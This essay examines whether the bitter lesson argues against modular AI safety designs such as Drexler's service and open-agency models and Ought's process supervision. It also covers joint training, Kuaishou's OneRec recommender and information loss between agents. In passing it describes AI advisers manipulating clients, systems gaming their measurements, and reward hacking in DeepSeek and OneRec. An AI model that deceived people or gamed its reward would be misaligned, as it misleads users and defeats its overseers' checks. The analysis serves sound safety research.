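# The bitter lesson and the competitiveness of modular AI designs

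## What the bitter lesson says and which AI designs it is used against

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the domain. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist best known for reinforcement learning, drew it from seventy years of research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He called it bitter because researchers had favoured the losing approach.

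People have since applied the bitter lesson to the design of safe AI, which Sutton did not address. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe divide the work among separate parts, so that no single system plans, decides and acts on its own. If the bitter lesson covers such designs, they will perform worse than single systems trained as a whole, and nobody will use them even if they are safe. Whether it does depends on what Sutton claimed, which is narrower than the slogan.

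### Sutton's claim and his cases

Sutton attributes the bitter lesson to the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this trend as a generalisation of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). If the cost halved every two years, a fixed budget would buy 32 times as much computation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A typical research project ends long before then, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed. Under that assumption, almost the only way to improve a program is to put more of what they know into it, even though much more computation will become available soon after they publish.

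Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but he thinks they compete in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, people become attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method so that it gains less from extra computation. Only the last reason is technical, and it is the main one people rely on when they apply the lesson to system design.

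Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through a massive number of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had pursued programs that used human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they dismissed Deep Blue's approach as brute force. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had first tried to avoid search by exploiting special features of the game, but the programs that succeeded searched at scale and learned a value function (an estimate of how good a position is) by playing against themselves.

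The turning point in speech recognition was a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Entrants that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems that used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the product of a sequence of unobserved states. In computer vision, programs once looked for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed features known as SIFT. The neural networks that replaced them all retain only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and certain invariances.

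Sutton finds a common sequence in these cases. Researchers build in knowledge, which helps in the short term, but the gains level off and the knowledge begins to obstruct progress. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, using search or learning at scale. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that keep improving however much computation becomes available. He advises researchers to build in methods for discovering things and leave out the discoveries themselves, including simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries.

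Some later developments fit the sequence well. Convolution was one of the few ideas that Sutton still found in vision systems in 2019. Nottingham's *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* describes how the Vision Transformer did without it. The network cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, and it matched the best systems after training on more than 300 million images. In speech, the model wav2vec 2.0 learned its own representation of sound, whereas earlier systems computed hand-designed frequency features and passed them to a hidden Markov model.

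Chess is a less clear example. In rough notes on the essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions per second at its peak but scored them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. Its designers derived some of them from expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. One feature treats a pawn that may be able to capture an enemy pawn as partly transparent to a rook on the same file, and the designers considered it critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid. DeepMind's AlphaZero later taught itself chess without hand-made features, which supports Sutton's view of the long-term trend, but Nielsen guesses that the same approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

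More important for safety designs, at least two of Sutton's four winners were systems of separate parts. Deep Blue consisted of a search procedure and a separate scoring function, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in it. The speech recognisers that used hidden Markov models, at least in the form that Nottingham describes, took their input from a hand-designed first stage. These systems won because they could use a great deal of computation, and their division into parts did not prevent that.

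### Three readings of the lesson

People who cite the lesson may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims have different consequences for design.

The most modest claim is that built-in knowledge helps early and hinders later. Let $K(C)$ be the performance of a system with built-in knowledge given computation $C$, and $G(C)$ the performance of a general method. On this claim, $K(C) > G(C)$ while $C$ is small, but $K$ then flattens and the curves cross at some $C^*$, beyond which $G$ stays ahead. Sutton offers no way to estimate $C^*$. Nielsen objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the claim tells a developer little about which design to choose for the next few years.

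Sutton opens with a stronger claim, that general methods win. This does not follow from the crossing of two curves, since a better piece of human understanding could also overtake an old one. Nielsen's example is integer factorisation (splitting a whole number into its prime factors), where he judges that human insight into algorithms has brought far more progress than Moore's law. He also mentions operating systems and pocket calculators, which engineers write as ordinary programs. Nielsen says that dismissing these examples as not AI problems comes close to defining AI as whatever hand-written programs do badly.

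A clearer exception comes from physics. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist whom Nielsen quotes, says that some problems in lattice field theory (the simulation of quantum fields on a grid) are nearly hopeless for traditional deep learning but become workable when researchers build the problem's symmetries into the network. Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out. In the same exchange, Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Both were commenting on Twitter and gave no measurements, but the distinction is plausible because a symmetry of a physical theory can be exact, whereas a chess player's rule of thumb is an approximation that more search can improve on.

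The strongest reading of the bitter lesson, that larger models always win, is the only one that favors a single huge network, and it has the least support in Sutton's text. According to Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, scaling in AI means making models larger and training them on more data with more computation. *Bitter Economics*, from the venture capital firm a16z, gives an investor's version, that brute-force computation is the best choice whenever it competes with clever algorithms or engineering. Sutton does not claim that larger models always win. Search is one of his two methods, and a search can use any amount of computation while its program stays small. Developers can also use more computation by training a model for longer, or by running one model many times to propose and check answers.

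Sutton was writing about how to do research, and did not discuss safety or how engineers should divide software into parts. Anyone who uses the lesson to argue against a safety design is extending it, and needs a separate argument for doing so.

### Components, pipelines and end-to-end learning

Ought, a research organisation that has worked on AI for tasks such as scientific literature review, gives the example of a system that answers questions by searching the web. One way to build it uses three neural networks: one turns a question into search queries, another picks relevant extracts from the results, and a third condenses long answers. Each network is a *component*, a part of a system with its own defined task, inputs and outputs. Components that pass work to one another in a fixed or planned order form a *pipeline*. An *interface* is the channel and format through which one component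 passes information to another; in this example, the interfaces carry text. A *decomposed design* is any system that divides its work among components with separate roles, whether or not the order is fixed.

The alternative is *end-to-end learning*, in which developers train a whole system, from raw input to final output, on one measure of the final result. Here a single network would map questions to answers, and training would adjust every part of it to improve the answers. Some systems combine the two approaches. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that Ought cites, kept the steps of the pipeline but used ratings of its final answers to learn which queries to issue.

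A system whose diagram shows separate, labelled components may still be trained as a whole. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has one network that represents the state of a game, another that predicts the next state and a third that estimates values and actions, but DeepMind trains all three together. As Ought points out, the network that looks like a model of the world therefore need not contain anything a person could interpret as one.

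A *general model* is a single model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, such as a large language model. A model's *harness*, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the code, prompts, tools and workflow around the model when people use it.

### Where the safety designs expect safety to come from

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals. In his account, no single system has to be able to do everything, because general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of services, including translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, and the development of new services on demand.

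Drexler expects safety to come partly from the limits on each task. A translation system may need broad knowledge of history and chemistry to translate well, but its goal is only to translate the text in front of it. Gathering resources or protecting itself against shutdown would waste effort, and he argues that training for efficiency would tend to remove such behaviour. He also separates development from use, so a deployed service does not rewrite itself and developers can test a stable product before they release it. Services can check one another, with some criticising what others propose. People can control what information and resources cross a component's boundary even if they cannot see how it works inside. He does not present this as a full solution, and he warns that AI services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

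Drexler also anticipated the objection from end-to-end learning. He expects developers to use it inside services, where it is powerful. But he doubts that anyone would gain by training conversation, driving and AI research as one task, since it is hard to say what inputs and objective would train each of them well. He adds that separate components can bring in experience that a single task lacks. For example, driving data rarely shows children chasing balls into the road, but children chase balls constantly on playgrounds, and a general model of human behaviour could learn this there.

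Large language models have weakened this part of his case. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective written more than four years later, faults the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models (another name for general models) and for leaving the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. That criticism seems right. A commenter on the retrospective's LessWrong copy goes further and sees a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity. This confuses using one model in many roles with giving a single running copy all those roles at once, and developers can do the first without the second.

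Drexler rebuilt his proposal on that distinction in *The Open Agency Model*, which separates proposing a plan, approving it and carrying it out. Generative models produce a range of plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a budget and a schedule, while monitors report back. He stresses that the architecture specifies roles and relationships but not what fills them, so large, arbitrarily capable models could play every part. The separation is meant to provide safety because the model that proposes a plan must put it in a form that other components can interpret, a critic can reject it, and a different system executes it. Drexler does not assume that the models are perfectly aligned, and he hopes that imperfectly aligned ones will do less damage under this arrangement.

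An argument about advice in his 2019 report shows how much can hang on where the roles divide. Drexler makes it in words, but symbols shorten it. Suppose an AI adviser proposes a plan $a$, the client adopts it with probability $p(a)$, the plan is worth $v(a)$ if adopted, and doing nothing is worth zero. An adviser that developers train on results will maximise

$$p(a)\,v(a),$$

and it can raise that number by raising $p(a)$, which includes misleading the client about costs and risks. If they instead score the adviser on results *given* adoption, it maximises $v(a)$ alone. The probability of adoption drops out, and the reward for manipulation goes with it. The protection lies wholly in what the developers choose to score. If they trained the entire chain from proposal to outcome on the final result, $p(a)$ would come straight back. Drexler concedes that commercial competition may push the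 same way, because developers whose success depends on demand for advice have a reason to make it appealing.

He has kept the same general position since. He allows in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He still maintains in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that structured workflows can steer superintelligent-level capabilities without autonomous agents.

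Ought's design relies much more heavily on human understanding. For a literature review, a person would clarify the question, search for candidate papers, check each study for relevance, randomisation and risk of bias, discard those that fail and synthesise the rest, relaxing the question if no studies remain. Ought wants AI systems to consist of steps like these, each of which makes sense by itself. It prefers to train them by *process supervision*, which judges a system by whether its steps are sound, rather than by *outcome supervision*, which judges only the final result. The worry about outcome supervision is that a capable enough system will find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. If builders understand what each component is for, and have reasons other than the final score to expect it to do that job, there is no final score to game. Ought calls this "safety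 by construction".

On this scale, Ought places Drexler's services somewhere in the middle, because their roles are clear from outside but developers train each one on outcomes. Ought would also limit how much black-box computation the system uses and how much of its intermediate state is unreadable to people. The limit on black-box computation conflicts with Sutton's argument more directly than any other measure in these proposals, because he expects computation to determine which designs succeed.

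### The argument against these designs

Ought plainly states the case against its own approach. Vision and language processing began with structured systems, but end-to-end systems replaced them and now perform much better on standard benchmarks. Ought describes this history as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Its contrast between structured and end-to-end systems differs somewhat from Sutton's contrast between human knowledge and computation. Deep Blue, for example, won through computation without end-to-end learning.

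Raykar (2025), writing as a software practitioner, applies the lesson against harnesses, specifically long instruction files full of pleas and threats, and elaborate workflows and roles that prescribe how a model should work. He accepts that some of these tricks were necessary for weaker models, but thinks they now risk working against what the model has learned. He recommends an environment that gives the model feedback instead. Raykar is concerned with performance, not safety. But an open agency also consists of assigned roles, so a reader who accepts his advice without qualification has a reason to drop open agencies as well.

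With its usually unstated steps written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Bounded services, human-understandable steps and separate planning, approval and execution all depend on structure that humans choose.
2. Human-chosen structure loses to general methods as computation grows.
3. Developers adopt what performs best.
4. Therefore developers will abandon these designs, or hollow them out by keeping the named parts while a jointly trained system does the real work.

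Premise 1 is much more true of some designs than others. Ought's literature review spells out how to do the task, although Ought would prefer the system to decompose tasks itself as it runs, because that scales better. An open agency fixes who may propose, approve and act, but leaves the content of the plan to the models. The relevant evidence comes from systems that use one general model in several bounded roles, because they show how little hand-chosen structure a decomposed design needs.

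Most of the dispute concerns premise 2. Sutton's cases and the Vision Transformer support it for structure that encodes beliefs about how to see, listen or play. They are much weaker evidence about dividing labour as such. Testing that requires comparisons that give a single model and a group of components the same amount of computation, and measurements of what is lost at the interfaces. The premise gains support when newer general models make workflows unnecessary. Pipelines that keep improving as developers put more computation into them would count against it, because their $K(C)$, in the notation above, would not flatten and a crossing point would not be guaranteed.

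Sutton does not state premise 3. He writes about which methods work, but companies also care about cost, liability and what they can repair. Drexler accepts the premise for fast, tactical decisions such as missile guidance and financial trading, where slower human control loses. He rejects it for strategy, arguing that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally suggest excellent options, so little is lost by leaving the choice to a person. Readers of *The Open Agency Model* debated whether open agencies could compete, but none of them measured anything. One doubted that open agencies would be fast or cheap enough. Another, defending the idea, estimated that they would need perhaps 10 to 20 times the hardware at the time of use, and argued that companies answerable for harm would pay for it.

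Ought observes that DeepMind and OpenAI tended to favour outcome-based methods even where these worked worse, which complicates premise 3. If so, researchers' preferences and existing infrastructure determine which approach wins in some cases, and future laws might do so in others. Self-driving cars, speech translation, robotics and document reading are better guides than predictions, because developers in those fields have had to choose between structured and end-to-end systems for products that must work.

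Hollowing out is the more plausible of the two outcomes in step 4 because it requires no open decision to give up on safety. Ought expects teams to keep tuning components against a global measure until the parts no longer make sense in isolation. But the conclusion follows only if "structure" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. In Sutton's cases it means *engineered domain knowledge*, human beliefs about how to solve a task, which researchers build into the system by hand. A rule that the planner may not execute its own plan is a *safety constraint*, a limit people impose, to prevent harm, on what a system may see, do, decide or pursue. Such a rule need not contain any belief about how to solve the task.

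## Training the whole system together or its parts separately

Joint training is the most likely way for a team to end up with a design that is modular in name only, because joint training tends to work, at least on the measure the team chose.

### How a final error reaches every part

Take a system of two components. The first has adjustable numbers $\theta$ and turns an input $x$ into a message $m = f_\theta(x)$. The second has adjustable numbers $\phi$ and turns the message into an output $y = g_\phi(m)$. The developers score the output with a loss $L(y)$, where lower is better. Joint training uses *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the loss to find how a small change in each number would affect it. For the first component,

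$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

The middle factor measures how the second component's output changes when the message changes. If part of the message has no effect on that output, the factor is zero there and training does not adjust that part. If the second component handles certain messages badly, training pushes the first component away from sending them. The second component also adapts, because it trains on the messages it will actually receive, including any errors in them.

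Separate training drops the middle factor. People decide what a good message looks like, train the first component to produce it, and train the second on good messages. Each component is therefore trained toward a proxy for the final result.

On the measure $L$ itself, perfect joint training cannot do worse. If separate training produces $\theta_s$ and $\phi_s$, then

$$\min_{\theta,\phi} L(\theta,\phi) \le L(\theta_s,\phi_s),$$

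because the separately trained pair is one of the pairs that joint training could have chosen. This promises less than it seems to. It covers a single measure, on the training data, and it assumes that training finds the best pair.

Suppose a question-answering system has an extractor, which picks passages from the web, and a reader, which answers from them. The extractor can send its best passage, which is the right one 80% of the time, or its best five, which include the right one 95% of the time. If we judge the extractor by the share of its passages that are relevant, sending one scores 80% and sending five scores 19%, even though sending five gives the reader the right passage more often.

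There are also two possible readers. One trained on the right passage alone, and it answers correctly 95% of the time when it gets exactly that, but only 60% of the time when four irrelevant passages come too. The other trained on cluttered input and scores 90% and 88%. On the clean test, the first reader wins. If neither can answer without the right passage, the whole system scores as follows:

| | Reader trained on clean input | Reader trained on cluttered input |
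|---|---|---|
| One passage | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% |
| Five passages | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% | 0.95 × 0.88 = 83.6% |

The two components that score best on their own tests reach 76% when combined, while the two that score worse reach almost 84%. A team that changes one component at a time will not find the better pair, because either change alone makes the system worse. Joint training adjusts both components at once, so it can find the better pair, but it isn't guaranteed to.

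The developers could also repair the proxies by hand, by scoring the extractor on whether the right passage appears anywhere in what it sends and training the reader on the extractor's real output. Both components would keep their roles. But someone has to notice that the old proxies were wrong, and any proxy reflects a human belief about what helps the final result. To that extent, the bitter lesson applies to separately trained components even when the division of labour isn't based on a theory of the task.

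### What joint training does to the meaning of a component

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes outcome-based optimisation as an attractor, a state that systems drift into and stay in, because each round of tuning raises the global metric and blurs the components' roles. In the example above, the extractor might learn to send passages that the reader handles well. Someone checking the passages could then no longer tell whether they supported the answer.

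Ought thinks that process-based systems might also sustain themselves. In its scenario, one part of the system suggests each action and gives reasons for it. At some point, this part suggests changing some weights merely because the change would improve overall results, though it would also make the system less modular. Another part evaluates the suggestion and rejects it, because the system requires every component always to have a clear role independent of the global objective.

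Ought says this attractor looks much narrower than the other. It works only within individual systems, and it needs a fairly sharp line between components that have a clear role and components that do not. But Ought would still be fairly satisfied if, around the time AI transforms the world, most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome optimisation.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the essay, asked why the people who maintain a system would add such an invariant. He argued that in any real deployment they would face strong pressure to optimise end to end for the outcome. This seems to defeat the claim that process-based systems could sustain themselves, since the fourth step assumes the commitment it is supposed to explain. The objection doesn't settle whether an outsider, such as a regulator or customer, could impose the invariant and keep it in place.

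Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that a system optimised only for results on its training data may fail when conditions change, which its owners would care about even if they ignored wider risks. Vendrov thought that if modular systems won, it would be because many products can share the cost of training a generic component. He was also less sure than Ought that structure makes a system easier to understand. He thought that if he knew a machine-learning system's training objective and environment, he could probably predict its failures better than those of equally capable human-written software thousands of lines long. On that view, people should use their limited supervision to specify the outcome better.

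A commenter on Drexler's service proposal suggested a middle course between separate services and a single network, in which services are trained through one another. For example, a language service might supply its representation of text to a spelling corrector, a translator and several classifiers. Each of these could send its errors back to the language service, and training on those errors would improve the representation for all of them. Where a link between services is not smooth enough for exact gradients, developers could estimate the gradients by sampling. Waymo similarly trains the components of its self-driving system jointly.

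The services would keep separate names and tasks, but the commenter who replied in that discussion pointed out that the shared representation would grow more specialised to those services and harder for people to read. The commenter also conjectured that such a network, trained as a whole, would be equivalent to some agent that maximises a single utility function. Nobody in the exchange proved this, but if it is right, joint training could bring back the unified optimiser that Drexler wanted to avoid, even though a diagram of the system would still show a collection of services.

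How much transparency remains depends a good deal on what passes between the parts. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a measure of how much a model can compute in sequence without producing anything readable. Under this measure, text between steps counts as readable only if the model started from natural language, its output space has not grown, nobody has modified it to read the tokens as another type of data, and training does not treat the tokens as continuous values to backpropagate through.

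The shared numerical representation in the language-service proposal would fail this test. Services that exchange ordinary text and learn from rewards for the final result could pass it, but this is only a modest assurance, because Redwood Research deliberately does not say how much reinforcement learning makes such text uninterpretable.

### Kuaishou's replacement of a recommendation pipeline

The older recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, was a cascade in which a retrieval stage found candidate videos, a pre-ranking stage narrowed them down, and a ranking stage ordered the rest. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by the company's OneRec team, more than half of the serving resources went to communication and storage. The ranking models used only 4.6% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity in training and 11.2% in live use, compared with about 40% for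 large language models. Different stages also had different objectives, of which the company had hundreds.

OneRec generates its recommendations with a single network. A tokenizer gives every video three codes, from coarse to fine, based on its content and on which videos attract the same viewers. The network uses a user's history to generate the codes of videos to show next. It first learns to predict videos that users were shown in the past. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for videos that a separate *reward model* predicts the user will like. The team trained on 90 servers with eight graphics processors each, and a version with 0.935 billion parameters converged after about 100 billion samples.

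Hardware use rose to 23.7% in training and 28.8% in live use, and operating cost fell to 10.6% of the old pipeline's. The team tested OneRec live for a week on 5% of traffic from two apps with a combined 400 million daily users. It compared the old pipeline with two versions of OneRec: the generative model alone, already tuned by reinforcement learning, and the same model with the reward model choosing among the videos it generated.

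| Change against the old pipeline | Generative model alone | With reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Follows, Kuaishou | −2.88% | +3.24% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | −1.56% | +5.27% |

Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% in time spent as statistically significant, so the second version was clearly better. The company expanded OneRec to about 25% of requests on the main apps and to all requests in its local-services business, where sales value had risen by 21% in tests.

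This is good evidence that a long cascade can waste money and hardware, but weaker evidence that one jointly trained network beats a system of parts. The single network only matched the old pipeline on time spent and did worse on likes, follows and comments. The gains came when a second model, trained separately on objectives that people selected, evaluated the first model's proposals. The tokenizer, which grouped videos by clustering, was also a separate component. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the new model used about ten times as much computation as the old one and ran on heavily optimised infrastructure.

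The trials also showed that a single metric can miss problems. In one trial, the team rewarded the model only for the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. With 32 generated candidates, reinforcement learning raised time spent from 0.10% below the old system to 0.39% above it, but lowered the number of videos viewed from 4.18% below to 9.87% below. OneRec also showed many more clips from viral content farms unless engineers filtered its output. The team later added a penalty for such clips to the reward, which cut their exposure by 9.59% without reducing time spent.

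According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the second version increased time spent on the two apps by 0.467% and 0.741% over the first. It replaced an architecture that had used 97.66% of its computation to read the user's context. But when the team turned off caching, so that every request in a small test group went to the new model, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% on one app and 36.7% on the other, a serious problem for a platform that depends on new creators.

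More recent work from Kuaishou partly reverses the joint training. In *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) explain that when every objective shares one decoder (the part of the network that generates the codes), an update for one objective changes the computation for all the others. They keep a shared general decoder but give each objective its own small set of added weights, and block each objective's gradient from reaching the shared weights or the other objectives' weights. Engineers also assign each decoder a quota of candidates.

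With the same number of candidates, this design found between 1.69% and 5.62% more of the target videos than a single decoder, depending on the measure. In a week-long live test on Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, time spent rose by 0.37% and the measure for new content by 2.09%. Running four decoders took 2.23 times as much computation as running one, so the comparison did not hold computation equal.

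One of their experiments reproduces the extractor-and-reader problem with real data. The decoders for long views and for watch time each scored best on their own target. But when the decoders ran independently, they proposed so many of the same videos that only about 208 of 512 candidates were distinct. The combined list contained 12.6% of the videos in the general test set, whereas the general decoder alone had found 15.4%. A simple rule that no decoder may propose a video another has already proposed raised the figure to 15.7%, without any sharing of gradients between decoders.

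The cascade has not disappeared either. Wang and colleagues describe a Brazilian pipeline that still ranks and re-ranks videos after the generative model has retrieved them. *DIRECTOR* (2026) reports a live test on Kuaishou's main app, in the re-ranking stage of the feed, where several generators make proposals and a common evaluator scores them. Kuaishou's OneRec absorbed much of the old pipeline, but the company still separates generating proposals from evaluating them.

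### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

Developers of reasoning models have to choose between process and outcome supervision even within a single network. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025) used outcome supervision to train R1-Zero, a first version of its open model DeepSeek-R1, with rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

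The laboratory had also tried a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps, and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that a step in general reasoning is hard to define, and that its correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels were poor and human labels do not scale. It also found that a learned judge encourages reward hacking, in which the model finds outputs that score well without being good. It acknowledged that such models help to rank finished answers or guide a search, but considered the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

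This is evidence against process supervision as an easy way to improve performance, but it may apply less broadly than it appears to. DeepSeek also avoided learned judges of *answers*, again for fear of reward hacking. Its method works because a program can check a mathematical answer, and nobody has a comparable program for checking whether a recommendation was good. When the OneRec team changed which model generated its training samples, the predicted-viewing score it was optimising rose by 5.61%, but actual time in the app rose by only 0.04%. *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the gap to slight reward hacking.

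Ought had made a related point about long-term tasks. Developers can easily collect results for predictions about the next 30 minutes, but not for predictions about the next 30 years, and much of policy and research is closer to the 30-year case. The final result of such work arrives too late to train on, so developers must either judge the process or use a short-term proxy that a system can learn to game.

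### Tasks where the final result teaches too little

Some of the sharpest criticism of end-to-end training predates current models. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) considered tasks that demand extremely high accuracy, such as driving. They constructed cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training on meaningful intermediate descriptions. Both worked for Mobileye, which sells driving systems, so they had a stake in the answer, but this doesn't affect the mathematics.

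A year later, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed that more examples may not help when the gradient carries almost no information. Suppose a component reads $k$ pictures and must give each a sign, $+1$ or $-1$. The final label is the product of the true signs, and the developers see only that product. Let $\varepsilon$ be the correlation between the component's signs and the true ones, which is near zero early in training. If the pictures are independent, the system's correlation with the final label is $\varepsilon^k$, and a small improvement in $\varepsilon$ changes it at the rate

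$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^k = k\,\varepsilon^{k-1}.$$

With five pictures and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rate is 0.0005. It would have been 1 if the developers had labelled each picture separately. The noise in the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so without those labels the learner would need roughly four million times as many examples to detect the improvement equally clearly.

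Their more general theorem covers any large set $H$ of possible target rules that are uncorrelated with one another. With squared error, the target $h$ affects the gradient only through its correlation with the network's own sensitivities. The squares of those correlations, added up over all the rules in $H$, cannot exceed a fixed amount $G^2$. The average rule therefore contributes at most

$$\frac{G^2}{|H|}.$$

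If the rule is the parity (odd or even) of some unknown subset of 30 bits, there are $2^{30}$ possible rules, more than a billion. The gradient is almost identical whichever rule is true, so following it gives almost no information about which one is correct.

These results remain valid, but they describe learners that start with no useful knowledge of the intermediate steps. Developers have since made pre-training routine, and it changes the starting point. Both OneRec and DeepSeek-R1 sample a group of outputs, score each with a reward $r_i$, and reinforce it according to

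$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If every output in the group fails, each $r_i$ equals the mean, so the gradient is again missing and the model learns nothing. But if a pre-trained model already solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 93% of the time. OneRec also began with an ability learned by imitation. The old cascade, a structured system, had chosen to show the videos in OneRec's training data, so it helped train the model that replaced it.

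Pre-training therefore weakens these theorems as an argument for separate components. A team can train each component on its own task until it works reasonably well, then tune them all together on the final result. The initial training supplies the gradient that training from scratch would lack. Components can still lose their original meaning when they are tuned together.

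## Information lost when one component passes work to another

When one component summarizes a long record for another, the second can use only what the summary kept. A result from information theory seems to make this limit a permanent disadvantage for modular designs, however well people train the components.

### Why a message cannot add information

The result is the data processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply to language models. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question and $C$ the full context available to a single model, including its own reasoning so far. Let $M$ be a message that one component computes from $C$ and sends to the next. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since $M$ comes from $C$ alone,

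$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C).$$

Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely names, and the context determines which one. If one component can pass only a yes or no to the next, the best message narrows the four names to two, and the next component guesses right half the time. A model with the whole context would always be right.

The lowest error rate achievable by a model that holds $C$ is also no higher than that of a component that sees only $M$. The model can compute $M$ from $C$, just as the first component would, and then apply the best possible method of guessing the answer from $M$. It would then make the same errors as a component that applies this method to $M$, and it may also have better methods available.

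This rules out a gain at the handoff but doesn't imply a loss. The two error rates are equal if the message keeps everything in $C$ that bears on the answer, or if the next component also receives the original record.

The argument assumes that the single model uses its context perfectly, but real models don't. Tran and Kiela write $\tilde{C}$ for the part of the context that a model effectively uses. The inequality still means that $M$ holds no more information than $C$, but $M$ may hold more or less than $\tilde{C}$. A pipeline that reads a record in short pieces may pick up facts that a single model misses when it reads the whole record.

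The inequality also assumes that no component adds new information. If a component searches the web or runs a test, its message depends on the world as well as on $C$, so the inequality no longer applies. A single model could often run the same search, so this assumption matters most when a design deliberately gives components access to different sources of information.

The copying argument in the proof sets no limit on how much computation the single model uses, so experiments are needed to find out whether it outperforms a modular system on an equal compute budget.

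### One model against five divisions of labour

Tran and Kiela used questions that require combining several facts, drawn from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. From MuSiQue they kept only the questions that need four steps. They tested models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single model received the whole budget of thinking tokens (the words and word fragments it can use for intermediate reasoning), while each decomposed design divided the same budget among its workers.

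In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, workers take them in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer. Other designs send subtasks to workers in parallel, give the full question to workers with different roles, or have two models answer and then criticise each other. Average accuracy over all models and both question sets was as follows:

| Thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate |
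|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The result does not hold at 100 tokens, where the single model loses to all four of these designs. Tran and Kiela set this row aside because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in either kind of system. The cap also seems to have done little to limit the sequential design with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 65.4% on FRAMES with 100 thinking tokens and only 69.1% with 10,000. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that their accounting for Gemini's thinking is approximate.

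At every larger budget, the single model was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The margin depended on whether a design split up the question. At 10,000 tokens, the three designs that give every worker the whole question (parallel roles, debate, and one in which a judge picks among independent answers) each averaged between 42.0% and 42.3%, about the same as the single model. The two designs that split the question into steps or subtasks averaged 38.7% and 39.9%. This is roughly what one would expect from the theorem, since a worker that has the whole question depends less on what another component passes on.

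The failures suggest that lost information was only part of the problem. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, there were 124 MuSiQue questions that only the single model answered correctly and 72 that only the sequential system did. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but did not reach the final output. In the other 101, it never appeared. Tran and Kiela found that the sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and things, and tended to drift from the question. The same breadth helped it find some of the 72 answers that the single model missed.

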